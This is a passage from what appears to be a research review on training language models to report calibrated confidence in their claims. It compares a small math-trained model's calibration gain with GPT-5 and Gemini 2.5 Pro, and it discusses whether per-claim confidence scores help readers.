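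Wu and colleagues come closest to an answer. They trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics and tested it on hard problems from BeyondAIME, measuring both individual claims and whole responses. One version of their reward is algebraically the same as RLCR's. They calculated the ratio of correct to incorrect output among the output the model presents as correct, averaged over confidence thresholds. The gain is the logarithm of how much this ratio improves on the ratio for all output.

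| Level | Trained 4B model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 0.806 | GPT-5: 0.207 |
| Individual claims | 0.183 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.019 |

The gain measures how well a model sorts its own output, so the small model can score higher than GPT-5 without solving more problems.

The claim scores were trained only on final outcomes, without labels on individual steps, so here information about whole responses did improve the scores of their parts. Mathematics suits this method because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, and the same kinds of step recur in many problems, so a model can learn which kinds tend to appear in failed solutions. The method seems unlikely to work for biographies. Nearly every long biography contains an error, so almost all would be labelled "not entirely true", and the model would learn very little about any one claim from that label.

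CURE prints a confidence beside each claim in its final answer, but Liu and Wang did not test whether these numbers help readers make better judgments. In Band and colleagues' experiment, readers did make better-calibrated forecasts from text that expressed its uncertainty in words. That experiment did not test a separate score for each claim or a single score for the whole paragraph, so it doesn't show which would help readers more.
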